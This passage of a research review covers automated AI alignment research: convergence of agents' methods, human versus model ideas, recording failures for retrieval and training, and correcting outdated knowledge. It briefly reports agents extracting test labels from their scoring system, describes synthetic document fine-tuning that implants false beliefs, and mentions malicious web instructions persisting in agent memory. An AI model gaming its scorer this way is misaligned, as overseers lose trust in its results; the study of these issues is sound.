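In August, Chen and colleagues supplied agents with something much more specific, 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year. Each idea was a complete training method, including its objective and data. Agents that received an idea had to implement it faithfully first. They could then modify it, or abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Across seven alignment failures, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that did not.

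They also tested whether several human ideas would keep a team's search broad. On jailbreaks, they ran seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one, and seven in which each agent had a different one. They sorted the methods into eight families and calculated the entropy of every eleven consecutive methods, with a maximum of 3 bits.

The teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and those with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, roughly what ten methods from one family and one from another would give. Human ideas did not improve the results either. The unguided teams finished highest, though the differences were within the noise.

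The most likely reason for the different outcomes is that the two problems were at different stages. Weak-to-strong supervision had no good solution, so settling on self-training early could keep a team from finding something much better. The August failures had established fixes, and agents may have lost little by adopting them quickly.

The kind of guidance may also matter. A vague direction lets an agent look for a version of the approach that works. If a complete method does badly, the agent has little reason not to return to its default. Wen and colleagues saw something similar during development, when agents given specific ideas written in advance did much worse than agents given vague directions.

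The human ideas in August may also have been too familiar to broaden the search. AI judges rated novelty from 1 to 100, giving the human ideas 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The human researchers knew much of the same literature, so some of the convergence probably reflects the state of the field rather than a peculiarity of language models.

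The April comparison used only one team per condition, so chance may account for some of the benefit of assigned directions. The August jailbreak experiment, with seven teams per condition, is more reliable on this point.

### Rejecting familiar methods

A novelty filter had a more lasting effect on the agents' methods than a human starting idea did. Chen and colleagues reran the searches on sycophancy and power seeking with a judge that could search the web. The judge estimated how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature, and blocked any that scored 60 or below out of 100. Agents could resubmit any number of times.

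The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Some increase was inevitable because the filter selected for surprise. In the agents' benchmark scores, the filtered search beat the ordinary one on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking.

The methods performed less consistently in Petri, an audit in which an AI invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour. The novel method against power seeking made the model far safer than the ordinary method did. The novel method against sycophancy did worse than the ordinary one and was barely better than no training. Each result comes from a single filtered search, so the filter may not always have the same effect.

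The agents could therefore produce unusual methods that worked, but seldom proposed them by default. The filter also checked every proposal, while a starting idea affected only the first few. A laboratory that wants agents to act on an unusual research record may need to supply the text and also enforce its use throughout the project.

### Human and model ideas from the same literature

Two studies from 2026 compare models' ideas with what human researchers did. The first is *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* by Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026). They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences and, for each one, identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified all the human and model ideas.

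| | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Human authors changed one specific part of an existing method more often than models did. In a closer analysis of two models, replacing something was the main step in 9.1% of human ideas and 0.9% of model ideas.

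The models' preference for combining work may come from training, but the task could also have encouraged it. The prompt asked models to find gaps across a short list of papers, which makes ideas that combine them more likely. Human authors did not start from such a list, since the researchers reconstructed it afterwards. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that rewording the prompt made little difference, though every version presented the papers together.

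They also tested whether more detail would help. For 1,000 of the papers, two models read the earlier works in full and wrote summaries, which replaced the abstracts in the prompt. The researchers then compared the mix of human and model ideas using total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

Here $P(c)$ and $Q(c)$ are the shares of human and model ideas in category $c$. The result is the share of model ideas that would have to change category to match the human mix. Giving the models more information about the same papers made their ideas slightly less like human ones. For motivations, the result rose from 37.6% to 43.0% with Qwen3-8B and from 36.8% to 40.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

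This is some of the better evidence for a trained prior, because the models stayed the same while the context became richer. But the models wrote the summaries themselves, so they may have left out details that would have suggested a different kind of idea.

In the second study, *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI research, using literature published up to the end of 2025. They then looked for matches among papers from 2026. For each part of the idea, the table shows the share of 2026 papers on automated research that had a match when the models were assigned a topic.

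| Source of the match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 19.1% | 38.3% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.3% | 14.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.4% | 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Both models' proposals matched the field's problems and motivations far more often than its solutions. In one example, the problem was the delay when a large model has to fetch some of its components from slower memory. The human researchers retrained the model to reuse components it had recently fetched. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which components it would need next. Another proposal from the same AI model did involve retraining.

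However, human papers also match one another more often on problems than on approaches, because an approach is more specific. DeepSeek still fell from about 18% of the human level on problems to 3% on research plans, while Llama stayed at roughly a third of the human level on most parts. Models therefore clearly share problems more than solutions in absolute terms, but this is only partly true relative to human researchers.

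Zhong and colleagues also varied what the agents knew about their field. In automated research, they compared how many different tasks were addressed by DeepSeek's proposals and by an equal number of human papers.

| What the agent received | Different tasks |
|---|---|
| Only a definition of the field | 36 |
| A map of common tasks and methods | 39 |
| An assigned topic | 125 |
| An assigned topic and other agents' proposals | 192 |
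| Human papers, for comparison | 200 |

The map listed how common each task and method was, but it barely broadened the proposals. Assigned topics broadened them more, partly because the researchers had chosen topics from across the field. But the broader sets of proposals matched hardly any more of the human ideas. Context changed which problems the agents worked on, but it didn't bring their solutions much closer to the human ones.

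Proposals that didn't match human papers seemed weaker on average, though a mismatch doesn't prove that a proposal is bad. Eleven reviewers who did not know which documents came from AI rated the expected success of unmatched proposals at an average of 47 out of 100, compared with 54 for matched proposals and about 71 for human papers.

Four of the six models came out in 2026 and might have trained on some of the papers used for comparison. They matched human ideas at about 14% of the human level, while the two older models reached 26%, so any exposure to the papers in training gave the newer models no visible advantage. One might expect this if the papers were too recent to appear often in the training data. The models differed in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the training route.

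### Where agents did not converge

In one social science experiment, agents' methods were at least as varied as people's. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Codex's methods were about as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex.

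Codex and Claude Code had the same data and instructions, but their choice of methods differed. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its runs and never used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. These differences probably come from the language models or the software around them.

Context also changed the methods. When the prompt gave them the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration, both agents changed their methodological choices, although their average estimates stayed about the same.

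The task may explain why these agents didn't converge. An analyst is expected to try several reasonable ways of measuring the same effect, and there was no leaderboard to reward a single winner. The researchers also measured diversity more finely, recording up to 174 choices for each statistical model, such as which countries to include, while the August study sorted the jailbreak methods into eight families. Many of the August methods might look different from one another if researchers recorded every choice of data and training settings. The reported degree of convergence therefore depends partly on how broad the categories are.

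### Separating training from reading

The 98% figure for sycophancy could come from Opus 4.8's training or from the survey the agents read. The survey itself reflects both routes, because AI librarians wrote it and had probably trained on much of the same literature. That training may have influenced which papers they found and how they described them.

The runs with human ideas do not resolve this. Chen and colleagues point out that agents read the same kind of literature review whether or not they were given a human idea, so the comparison tests only the effect of who sets the initial direction. The sycophancy run without the survey or the internet comes closer to an answer, but the study reports only its score. Sorting that run's methods into families would be an easy next step. If nearly all of them still used the dominant approach, the survey could not be the cause, although agents might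 still have copied one another through the forum.

Most of the other studies did not vary retrieval alone either. In April, the researchers changed the assigned directions. Tang and Yang's frameworks added criticism and revision as well as search. Zhong and colleagues let every agent search the same literature, and Chen, Zhao and Cohan supplied the papers directly.

A more direct test would be to remove the forum and give matched teams surveys that recommend different methods, each backed by equally strong evidence. Retrieval would have the greater influence if the teams' methods followed their surveys, and training data would have the greater influence if the teams kept returning to the approach most common in the training literature.

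## How should a failed approach be recorded so that the failure is remembered?

A record of a failed approach should state the failure together with the method and the conditions under which it failed. Models trained on the record tend not to retain a verdict that is separate from the description, such as a "failed" label at the top of an entry. An agent that retrieves the record can usually read the label, but without the conditions it can't tell whether the failure applies to its own problem.

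### Why failures are a hard case

Researchers publish failures much less often than successes. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested what agents miss as a result by asking them 35 questions about dead ends in seven research-engineering tasks. Agents that had the source code and a write-up in the style of a published paper scored 15.7%, while agents with a structured record that included earlier failed runs scored 81.4%. Most of the answers were missing from the first group's materials, so the gap reflects what papers leave out more than how good the new format is. In 24,008 agent runs on such tasks, failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost. Better records couldn't save all of that, because an approach has to fail at least once before the failure can be recorded.

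A failure record also has to name the method that failed. Any account of M's failure in B mentions M, B and sycophancy together, much as an account of its success would. If a model learns that association but not that M failed, the record will make the model more likely to suggest M.

Finally, most of the record's value is in its description of the conditions under which the approach failed. In the April study, Wen and colleagues found that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but they think the same approaches might work on more capable ones. A log that left out the model's size could discourage later agents from trying a good idea.

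### What training picks up from a document

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of a document make synthetic document fine-tuning work. They began with poor documents that contradicted the intended story in places, stated it vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised the documents, targeting a different feature each time. Revisions that made the documents more consistent with the story or more direct in stating it substantially increased the model's belief in it, while realism mattered much less.

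The researchers also took a finished set of documents and attributed its claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody, which made no difference to how strongly models believed the claims. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but wrote them from more varied prompts, models answered direct questions about a fact almost the same way but applied it much more often in other tasks.

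An author should therefore state a failure outright and make sure that every account of it agrees. Adding a label such as "retracted" or "low confidence" would probably have little effect in training if a famous institution's name doesn't make a claim more believable. This is an inference, because these comparisons did not include such labels.

The experiments in *Negation Neglect* support this inference. Mayne and colleagues trained a large Qwen model on documents about six false claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The model accepted the claims 2.5% of the time before training.

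| How the training documents presented the claim | Belief after training |
|---|---|
| As true | 92.4% |
| As true, with notes before and after calling it false | 88.6% |
| As true, with notes that also gave the correct facts | 39.9% |
| As false within the sentence ("did not win") | 0% and 7% |

The last row covers only two of the claims. The model accepted the claims 15.3% of the time when it read the documents and their warning notes in context instead of being trained on them. A label that works well in retrieval can therefore fail almost completely in training.

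Expressions of doubt did no better. A smaller Qwen model's average belief in the claims rose from 12.0% to over 97%, even when they came with notes that they were fictional or had a 3% chance of being true. The evidence on retractions is anecdotal. In an online discussion, one of the researchers recalled early experiments in which models repeated a retracted paper's conclusions but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. The models may also have trained on copies from before the retraction, so it is still an inference that a "retracted" notice works like the notes in the experiment.

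This could be a problem for the short papers in which the August agents proposed their methods. The system froze each paper before the agent saw any results, which is good scientific practice because it kept the agent from adjusting its reasoning to fit the score. But if a developer trained a model on the papers about unsuccessful methods, with "failed" at the top of each, the model would see hundreds of words in favour of each method and one word against it. It might well learn the arguments for the methods without learning that they failed.

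### Formats for agents to read

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends writing up every experiment, including failures, so that the results survive when an agent's context is cleared. To preserve their results, the August agents relied on memory files that listed each attempt and its score.

A score alone is a poor record of a failure. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a method could fail because of a single benchmark or because it damaged general abilities. An agent that remembers only that a method was unsuccessful can't distinguish these cases from a method that had no effect. The evaluator returned separate results for each benchmark, which would be worth keeping in the memory file.

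The entries in the librarians' survey also gave the conditions under which their advice applied. For example, an agent added an entry on preserving general abilities and specified that the advice was for a model of about 2 billion parameters that had little general ability to lose. Such conditions can be predictions drawn from the literature, so an agent that tries the method should add the actual result to the entry.

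*The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed ledger of tried directions. The paper's system, BRED, develops machine-learning models over about ten rounds of experiments. For each round, the ledger records the goal, the starting point, each attempt and its score, and a short lesson.

A language model describes each attempt in the ledger from the code that ran, because the code may differ from the proposal. The lesson may include what the system tried, the settings and the score, but it must not attribute the outcome to a cause. Otherwise, every later round could inherit an explanation based on one noisy result.

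An agent may repeat a failed approach even when the record of the failure is clear. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a system whose instructions warned that training for 100 epochs (passes over the data) caused overfitting and should not be re-tested. Its agents tested it at least six times anyway, reasoning that "this time the context is different". They could not tell from the warning whether the difference mattered.

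One remedy is to make agents respond to each record. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) proposes a system in which a separate "curator" agent examines the code and output of a failed attempt. The curator must choose from fixed options to record what failed (such as the implementation or the method), how widely the failure applies, and whether to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or give up. The next agent must adopt or reject every record and explain why.

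On a set of scientific programming tasks, agents passed 31.6% on the first attempt and the same share when they simply tried again. With one record of the failed attempt, they passed 36.8%. They passed 47.4% with a record condensed from three failed attempts and 44.7% with the raw code and output from three rounds. These percentages are consistent with a test of 38 tasks, in which case the last two results would differ by one task.

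Wang also tested the records on three new problems about a little-studied pair of equations for waves and currents. Agents solved none without records, one with records of successes, and all three with records of failures. The result is promising, but the test was very small, and the bank held 43 failures and only 15 successes, so the agents with failure records had more to read.

### Reading more or less of the history

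BRED's controller is a language model that decides after each round whether to start again from the baseline, add a new mechanism to the best solution so far, refine that solution, or stop. To find out how much history the controller needs, Wang and colleagues varied what it could read on two tasks, time-series forecasting (scored by error) and image classification.

| What the controller read | Forecasting error | Classification accuracy |
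|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier rounds | 0.4299 | 83.71% |
| The last round only | 0.4244 | 84.01% |
| The best solution and every round | 0.4172 | 84.63% |
| Baseline, for comparison | 0.4382 | 81.20% |

Results improved on both tasks as the controller read more of the history. In the forecasting run with the full history, none of the first three rounds beat the baseline. The controller reviewed all three, concluded that those approaches were not working, and set a new goal of modelling how the measurements in the data affect one another. The next round beat the baseline, and later rounds built on that solution. Without any history, the system found its best result in round four, did not improve on it in the remaining six rounds, and repeated some directions.

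The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from remembering failures. The two restricted controllers also couldn't see the best solution, and the one with no history had to start from the baseline every time, so they may have done worse because they couldn't build properly on a success. The models that generated ideas could read the full ledger in every condition, which might have hidden some of the benefit of failure records. Each figure also appears to come from a single run. A better test would always show the controller the best solution and remove only the failed attempts from its history.

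Failure records may also narrow an agent's search. Liu and colleagues had pairs of agents try to improve on existing solutions to five tasks. Only one agent in each pair had access to records of earlier attempts. The agent with the records made useful progress sooner on all five tasks, but finished ahead on only three. On one of those three, the agent without records tried an approach after 19 minutes, abandoned it, and tried it again after 350 minutes.

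On a task about speeding up a calculation, however, the agent without records did better. It thought of compressing the input, an idea the records did not contain, while the other agent stuck to a design its records recommended. With an older model, the agent with records did better on this task. Stronger agents may need to treat records as evidence of what others have tried rather than as a complete list of options. The records also contained positive advice, so these results don't isolate the effect of recorded failures.

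### Complete logs and false dead ends

Wen and colleagues argue that the logs of automated researchers can fill the gap left by unpublished failures, because the logs include every negative result and every bad setting. They could serve both as training data for future automated alignment researchers and as a searchable record that saves others from repeating the failures.

Retrieval and training probably need different versions of the log. A raw log may contain pages of plans written in the expectation that a method will work, followed by one line with a disappointing score. An agent that retrieves the log can read to the end, but training a model on it could reinforce the expectation that the method works as well as teach the result.

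Logs also record actions, and the same problem can affect behaviour. In a further experiment in *Negation Neglect*, models trained on examples of bad conduct could adopt that conduct even when the examples began with a warning against it. Some of the April agents extracted test labels from their scoring system. A developer would be wise to remove such episodes from the training version of the logs instead of marking them as forbidden.

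A more basic problem is that the log may be wrong about what failed. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that scores badly because its gradients explode, making the weight updates so large that training breaks down. A search that uses only the score might drop the whole direction. An agent that reads the training logs could correct the settings, rerun the experiment and perhaps get a strong result. They base this argument on their experience during development and don't report how often it happened.

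In BRED's records, all ten attempts in two successive rounds of a task about detecting depression from speech ended without a score. That looks more like a shared fault than ten bad ideas. Yet the controller is instructed to treat repeated failures to run as evidence against a line of research. This may save time within one project, but another team could take the same entry as proof that the idea doesn't work.

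Several systems try to preserve the difference. *DAGLoop* (2026) links every observation to the conditions and the version of the method that produced it. *XScientist* (2026) keeps buggy, repaired and abandoned versions, so a later agent can see whether anyone fixed the problem. In *EvoScientist* (2026), a language model reads the proposal and a report on the experiments before deciding whether to record a failed direction. It should record one only if there is evidence that the method ran as intended, such as the same code having worked on another model.

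### The record about method M, rewritten

Suppose the original log entry is "Tried M on B for sycophancy. Failed." With some invented details, a version for training might read:

> Method M did not reduce sycophancy in model B, which has 2 billion parameters. Model B gave sycophantic answers to 40% of test questions before training with method M and 41% afterwards. In model A, which has 7 billion parameters, method M reduced the rate from 42% to 18%. The methods that failed to reduce sycophancy in model B include method M.

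Each sentence names the method and the model, and the first puts the negation next to the claim. The last sentence states the fact in reverse order, for an agent that starts from B. A developer would need many other documents with the same facts, such as a review of a research plan for B or a question with an explained answer. None of them should describe M as a success in B and correct that later.

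A version for retrieval can be less repetitive and hold more detail:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Method M did not reduce sycophancy in model B (2 billion parameters) |
| Result | 40% sycophantic answers before, 41% after; three runs, from 39% to 43% |
| Settings | 1,000 training examples; two learning rates; code version 14 |
| Checks | Training was stable; the same code reduced sycophancy in model A from 42% to 18% |
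| Possible cause | Model B produced too few good answers to learn from (untested) |
| Not tried | More examples; larger versions of model B |
| Reason to retry | A change listed under "not tried", or a bug in version 14 |
| Evidence | Code, training logs and model outputs, including a crashed run and its repair |

The title contains the result because an agent may see only the title when choosing what to open. An agent that believes "this time the context is different" can check that belief against the recorded reason to retry. The possible cause has its own field, marked as untested, so that nobody mistakes a guess for a finding.

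The checks should also determine whether a training version gets written. If the checks field is empty, we know only that one program scored badly, which is too little to train on.

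## How does each route go out of date, and how can an error be corrected?

Later work can overturn even a well-written record. Agents that use retrieval can often find the new result within days, and a corrected entry reaches everyone who opens it afterwards. Training adds the new result only when the developer releases a successor model, usually months later, and removing an error from a model's weights can damage other knowledge stored there. Retrieval can still spread errors, because old copies of a record survive in indexes and notes, and search tools often present withdrawn papers without a warning.

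### From publication to use

On a shared forum, other agents can read a result within minutes. A web search engine has to crawl the page first, which may take hours to a few weeks. On the training route, the wait is at least the time between a model's cutoff and its release.

| Model | Training data ends | Release | Shortest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 days |
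| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 126 days |

The dates for Fable 5 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. The cutoff for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and its announcement date comes from LLM Reference, a directory of models. If only the month of a cutoff is known, the calculation starts from the last day of that month.

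These waits apply to a result published just before the cutoff. A result published on 1 February 2026 came too late for Fable 5, so the first model it could have reached was Fable 5.1, seven months later. It might take even longer, because a new finding has few written accounts at first and a model usually needs many to learn it.

The gap then grows for as long as a model stays in use. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027, when its training data will be more than 16 months old. The *GPT-6 Astra* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the model as available until at least 8 September 2027, also more than 16 months after its cutoff.

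The two Anthropic studies had similar gaps between the end of the models' training data and publication. The agents in the April study ran on Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ends in August 2025 according to Anthropic, at least seven months before the study came out. The librarians in the August study ran on a model with the same cutoff. The researchers they served had a cutoff five months later, so the librarians depended more on search for recent work.

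### Forgetting during later training

A model's weights persist after a session ends, but later training changes them. Each update makes the new training text more probable and does nothing to preserve a fact learned from earlier text, unless the new text also relies on that fact.

Experiments on outdated software show how much damage further training can do, and one way to limit it. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained three small coding models to stop suggesting retired library functions. One method trained only against the retired functions. Another also trained the models on their own acceptable code for the same prompts. To measure the damage, the researchers gave the models unrelated prompts and counted how often they still chose the same function as before.

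| Model | Trained only against retired functions | Acceptable code added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 53.4% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 57.0% | 76.5% |
| StarCoder2 | 84.9% | 85.2% |

Adding acceptable code prevented most of the damage in one model and some of it in another, but made almost no difference in the third. This training deliberately targeted particular behaviour, so we can't use the figures to estimate how quickly a research finding fades during ordinary training. But they do suggest that developers should include some older material when they train a model on new findings.

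### When older accounts outnumber newer ones

A model can also learn a correction but still be more likely to repeat the older claim, because that claim appears so much more often in its training data. Suppose 1,000 documents report that method M works in model B, and then someone traces the result to a bug. If ten new documents a month mention the bug and none repeat the original claim, the correction will appear in only 120 of 1,120 documents after a year, or about 11%.

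*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding models on functions that developers had mostly retired before the models' training cutoffs. Every function had been retired before Qwen2.5-Coder's cutoff, yet on 1,401 prompts the model chose the retired function in all three attempts. Those prompts are only about 2% of the 65,596 pieces of code the researchers collected, but in each case newer training data failed to displace the old usage. The paper also cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of calls to retired functions, so the old usage stays in public code for future models to learn.

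Scientific papers have the same problem, because authors rarely rewrite them after a replication fails. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, measures the resulting distortion as a "null result gap":

$$\Delta = P(\text{literature presents a hypothesis as successful}) - P(\text{hypothesis is true})$$

Both probabilities refer to published hypotheses. In psychology, a well-known project replicated about 36% of 100 studies. If the literature presents 92% of its hypotheses as successful, the gap is 0.56, which Chauhan offers as a rough estimate.

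The gap affects retrieval too. In one of Chauhan's examples, an agent looks for ways to improve self-control and finds a large, consistent literature on ego depletion, the theory that willpower runs down with use. A large replication in 2016 found little support for the theory, but an agent that retrieves only the earlier papers would recommend it as a promising lead. Chauhan also argues that retrieval, summarising and automated review each favour positive findings, and together roughly double the distortion. That figure is illustrative, since it comes from multiplying three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2) rather than from measuring a real system.

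### Stale copies and lost context

A search index usually keeps its own copy of a page and updates it only after crawling the page again. If a figure in the post about M is corrected, searches may keep returning the old one until the next crawl. If the website closes, the index may still list the post, leaving the agent with a title and an excerpt that it can't check.

A database might contain one log in which M fails in B and another in which M succeeds after someone fixes a bug. If the entries have no dates or version numbers, an agent can't tell whether the successful run replaced the failed one or whether two equally good experiments gave conflicting results.

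Copies outside the index may never change. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, notes that readers can still come across an archived version from before a retraction, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the paper. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, points to PDFs that users upload to a language model. A PDF saved before the retraction won't show that the paper was retracted.

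An agent can also lose a record it has read. Its context disappears when the session ends, and agent software often summarises the earlier part of a long session to make room. "M failed in B with 1,000 training examples" may become "M failed in B", and later "methods like M don't work". Since each summary is based on the previous one, the agent can only recover the missing conditions by reopening the source, which it could do if every note included a link.

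### Correcting a shared entry

Correcting a database entry takes minutes and doesn't change any model's weights. Xu and colleagues count this among the main advantages of external stores, which people can also inspect and restore to an earlier state.

A bad edit spreads just as easily. Xu and colleagues warn about agents that can write untrusted text directly into a lasting store. A malicious instruction that an agent reads once, for example on a web page, could then influence its later sessions. A registry that agents can edit therefore needs a history of changes, and probably a review of each edit before it takes effect.

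A correction also doesn't automatically reach the documents that other agents have based on the entry. If a librarian summarised the log about M last month, the five researchers who read that summary will keep using the old result. The registry's maintainers could notify everyone who has opened an entry, or agents could recheck the entries a plan relies on just before starting the experiment.

### Editing the weights

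The quickest way to correct a trained model is to edit its weights directly. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. AdaLoRA was the best at introducing the new function, but it also changed about half of the models' unrelated output. AdaLoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and gives more capacity to the layers that seem to need it.

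The researchers therefore developed a variant, AdaLoRA-L, that edits only some of the layers. For each function, it scores layer $\ell$ by

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \frac{1}{|W_\ell|}\sum_{w \in W_\ell}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)^2$$

$W_\ell$ is the set of weights the method could edit in that layer, $|W_\ell|$ is the number of those weights, and $L$ is the loss on the name of the current function. A high score means that small changes to the layer strongly affect whether the model produces that name. Layers with high scores for every function probably hold general knowledge, so the method instead edits layers that matter mainly for the current function.

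The table shows the range across the three models. It includes AlphaEdit, the method that mostly failed to implant detailed false facts, and a replacement list that leaves the weights unchanged.

| Method | Current function on the edited prompt | Current function in other code | Unrelated output unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.0–3.3% | 0.8–2.6% | 86.4–99.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.8–7.1% | 4.0–5.8% | 67.2–88.4% |
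| AdaLoRA | 98.1–99.0% | 58.0–74.2% | 49.2–55.0% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2–99.2% | 74.3–84.3% | 80.0–88.1% |
| Replacement list | 97.8–98.2% | 96.6–97.6% | 86.3–99.2% |

An edit with AdaLoRA-L took about four seconds and hardly affected scores on HumanEval, a general programming test. The edit carried over to other code less reliably than the replacement list did.

The list pairs each retired function with its successor. When a program scanning the model's output finds a retired function, it deletes the text from that point, inserts the current name and has the model continue. This roughly doubles the time per answer, and the model may still supply parameters meant for the old function. On the edited prompts, AdaLoRA-L produced a completely correct line much more often than the list method did. In other code, the list method did at least as well, with 14% to 23% of lines completely correct, compared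 with 10% to 21% for AdaLoRA-L.

A laboratory could adapt the list to research records. A program could scan each agent's plan for "method M" and "model B" and insert the failure report whenever both appear. The agent would then see the report even if it wouldn't have searched for it. But the scan would miss plans that describe M without naming it.

### Unlearning an outdated answer

Editing requires a replacement answer, but sometimes a developer only wants the model to stop giving the wrong one. Machine unlearning does this by making unwanted text less probable. Liu and colleagues compared eight such methods and got the best balance from gradient difference, the method that adds acceptable code. In its simplest form, its update is

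$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\nabla\left(J_{\text{retain}} - J_{\text{forget}}\right)$$

Ordinary training lowers the loss on all the training text. Gradient difference lowers the loss on text the model should keep ($J_{\text{retain}}$) and raises it on text the model should forget ($J_{\text{forget}}$).

The researchers used prompts on which the original model had chosen the retired function at least once in five attempts. They also tested random labels, a method that trains the model to give unrelated answers to these prompts, and used AdaLoRA-L for comparison.

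| Method | Retired function | Current function | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28–34% | 14–20% | 32–57% |
| Gradient difference | 2–5% | 15–35% | 31–58% |
| Random labels | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% | 1–15% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.4–0.8% | 36–88% | 0–7% |

Random labels removed the retired functions almost completely, along with most of the models' ability to program. AdaLoRA-L lowered HumanEval scores by an average of 89.57%, although it had barely affected them in the earlier study. The difference is probably due to the number of edits, since Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to making many edits, while Lin and colleagues appear to have tested edits individually. A developer who can safely correct one finding this way may not be able to correct 500.

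Functions were harder to remove from a model if developers had retired them after its training cutoff. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used functions retired after its cutoff 16.0% of the time, compared with 3.5% for those retired before it. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 12.2% and 1.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the models had seen the newly retired functions only as valid code and had seen no sign of a replacement. The comparison includes only three such functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. If the pattern holds more generally, research findings may also be hard to correct in a released model, because those that need correcting are often the ones that later work overturned.

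Research findings are also harder to target than functions because they have no fixed names. A belief that M works in B can appear in any wording in a literature summary, a plan or a choice of baseline, so suppressing one sentence may leave the rest unaffected. It would probably be better for a developer to train on many documents that state the corrected finding, or to remove the mistaken documents before training the next model, though neither would help people who have already downloaded the old weights.

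### Retracted papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, so it is a good test of whether corrections reach a model. Thelwall tested the training route by asking three open-weight models, without internet access, whether 161 widely discussed papers had been retracted. All of them had been, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

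All three models recognised the same 14 papers as retracted, when chance would predict less than one, so they had learned something. But they usually gave wrong or vague reasons for the retraction. When they denied that a paper had been retracted, they often cited the lack of any mention in its title and abstract, so they may have failed to recall some retractions they had stored. False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of answers on a separate set of 34,070 papers.

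That set was supposed to contain only valid papers, but it accidentally included three with "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. When the three models received the full text of these papers, they recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases. Nine answers are a very small sample, and reading a label is an easy task. Still, the models were far better at recognising a retraction from one word in the context than at recognising much more famous retractions from their training.

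Search tools don't always show that a paper has been retracted. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested the free versions of nine AI tools between June and September 2025 for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They chose 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited in a database of retractions. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

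| Tool | Papers with all five answers right | Papers in overviews without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The last three tools are made for research, yet none handled a single paper correctly throughout. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. The researchers did not establish why these tools did worse, but the tools' indexes may have held the papers without the retraction notices.

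In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and recognised 46 retractions, while Grok 3 used 69 and recognised 32. Leaving out a retraction was a mistake, but naming the paper wasn't, because the question pointed to it. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, mainly because it invented references in 82 of its answers.

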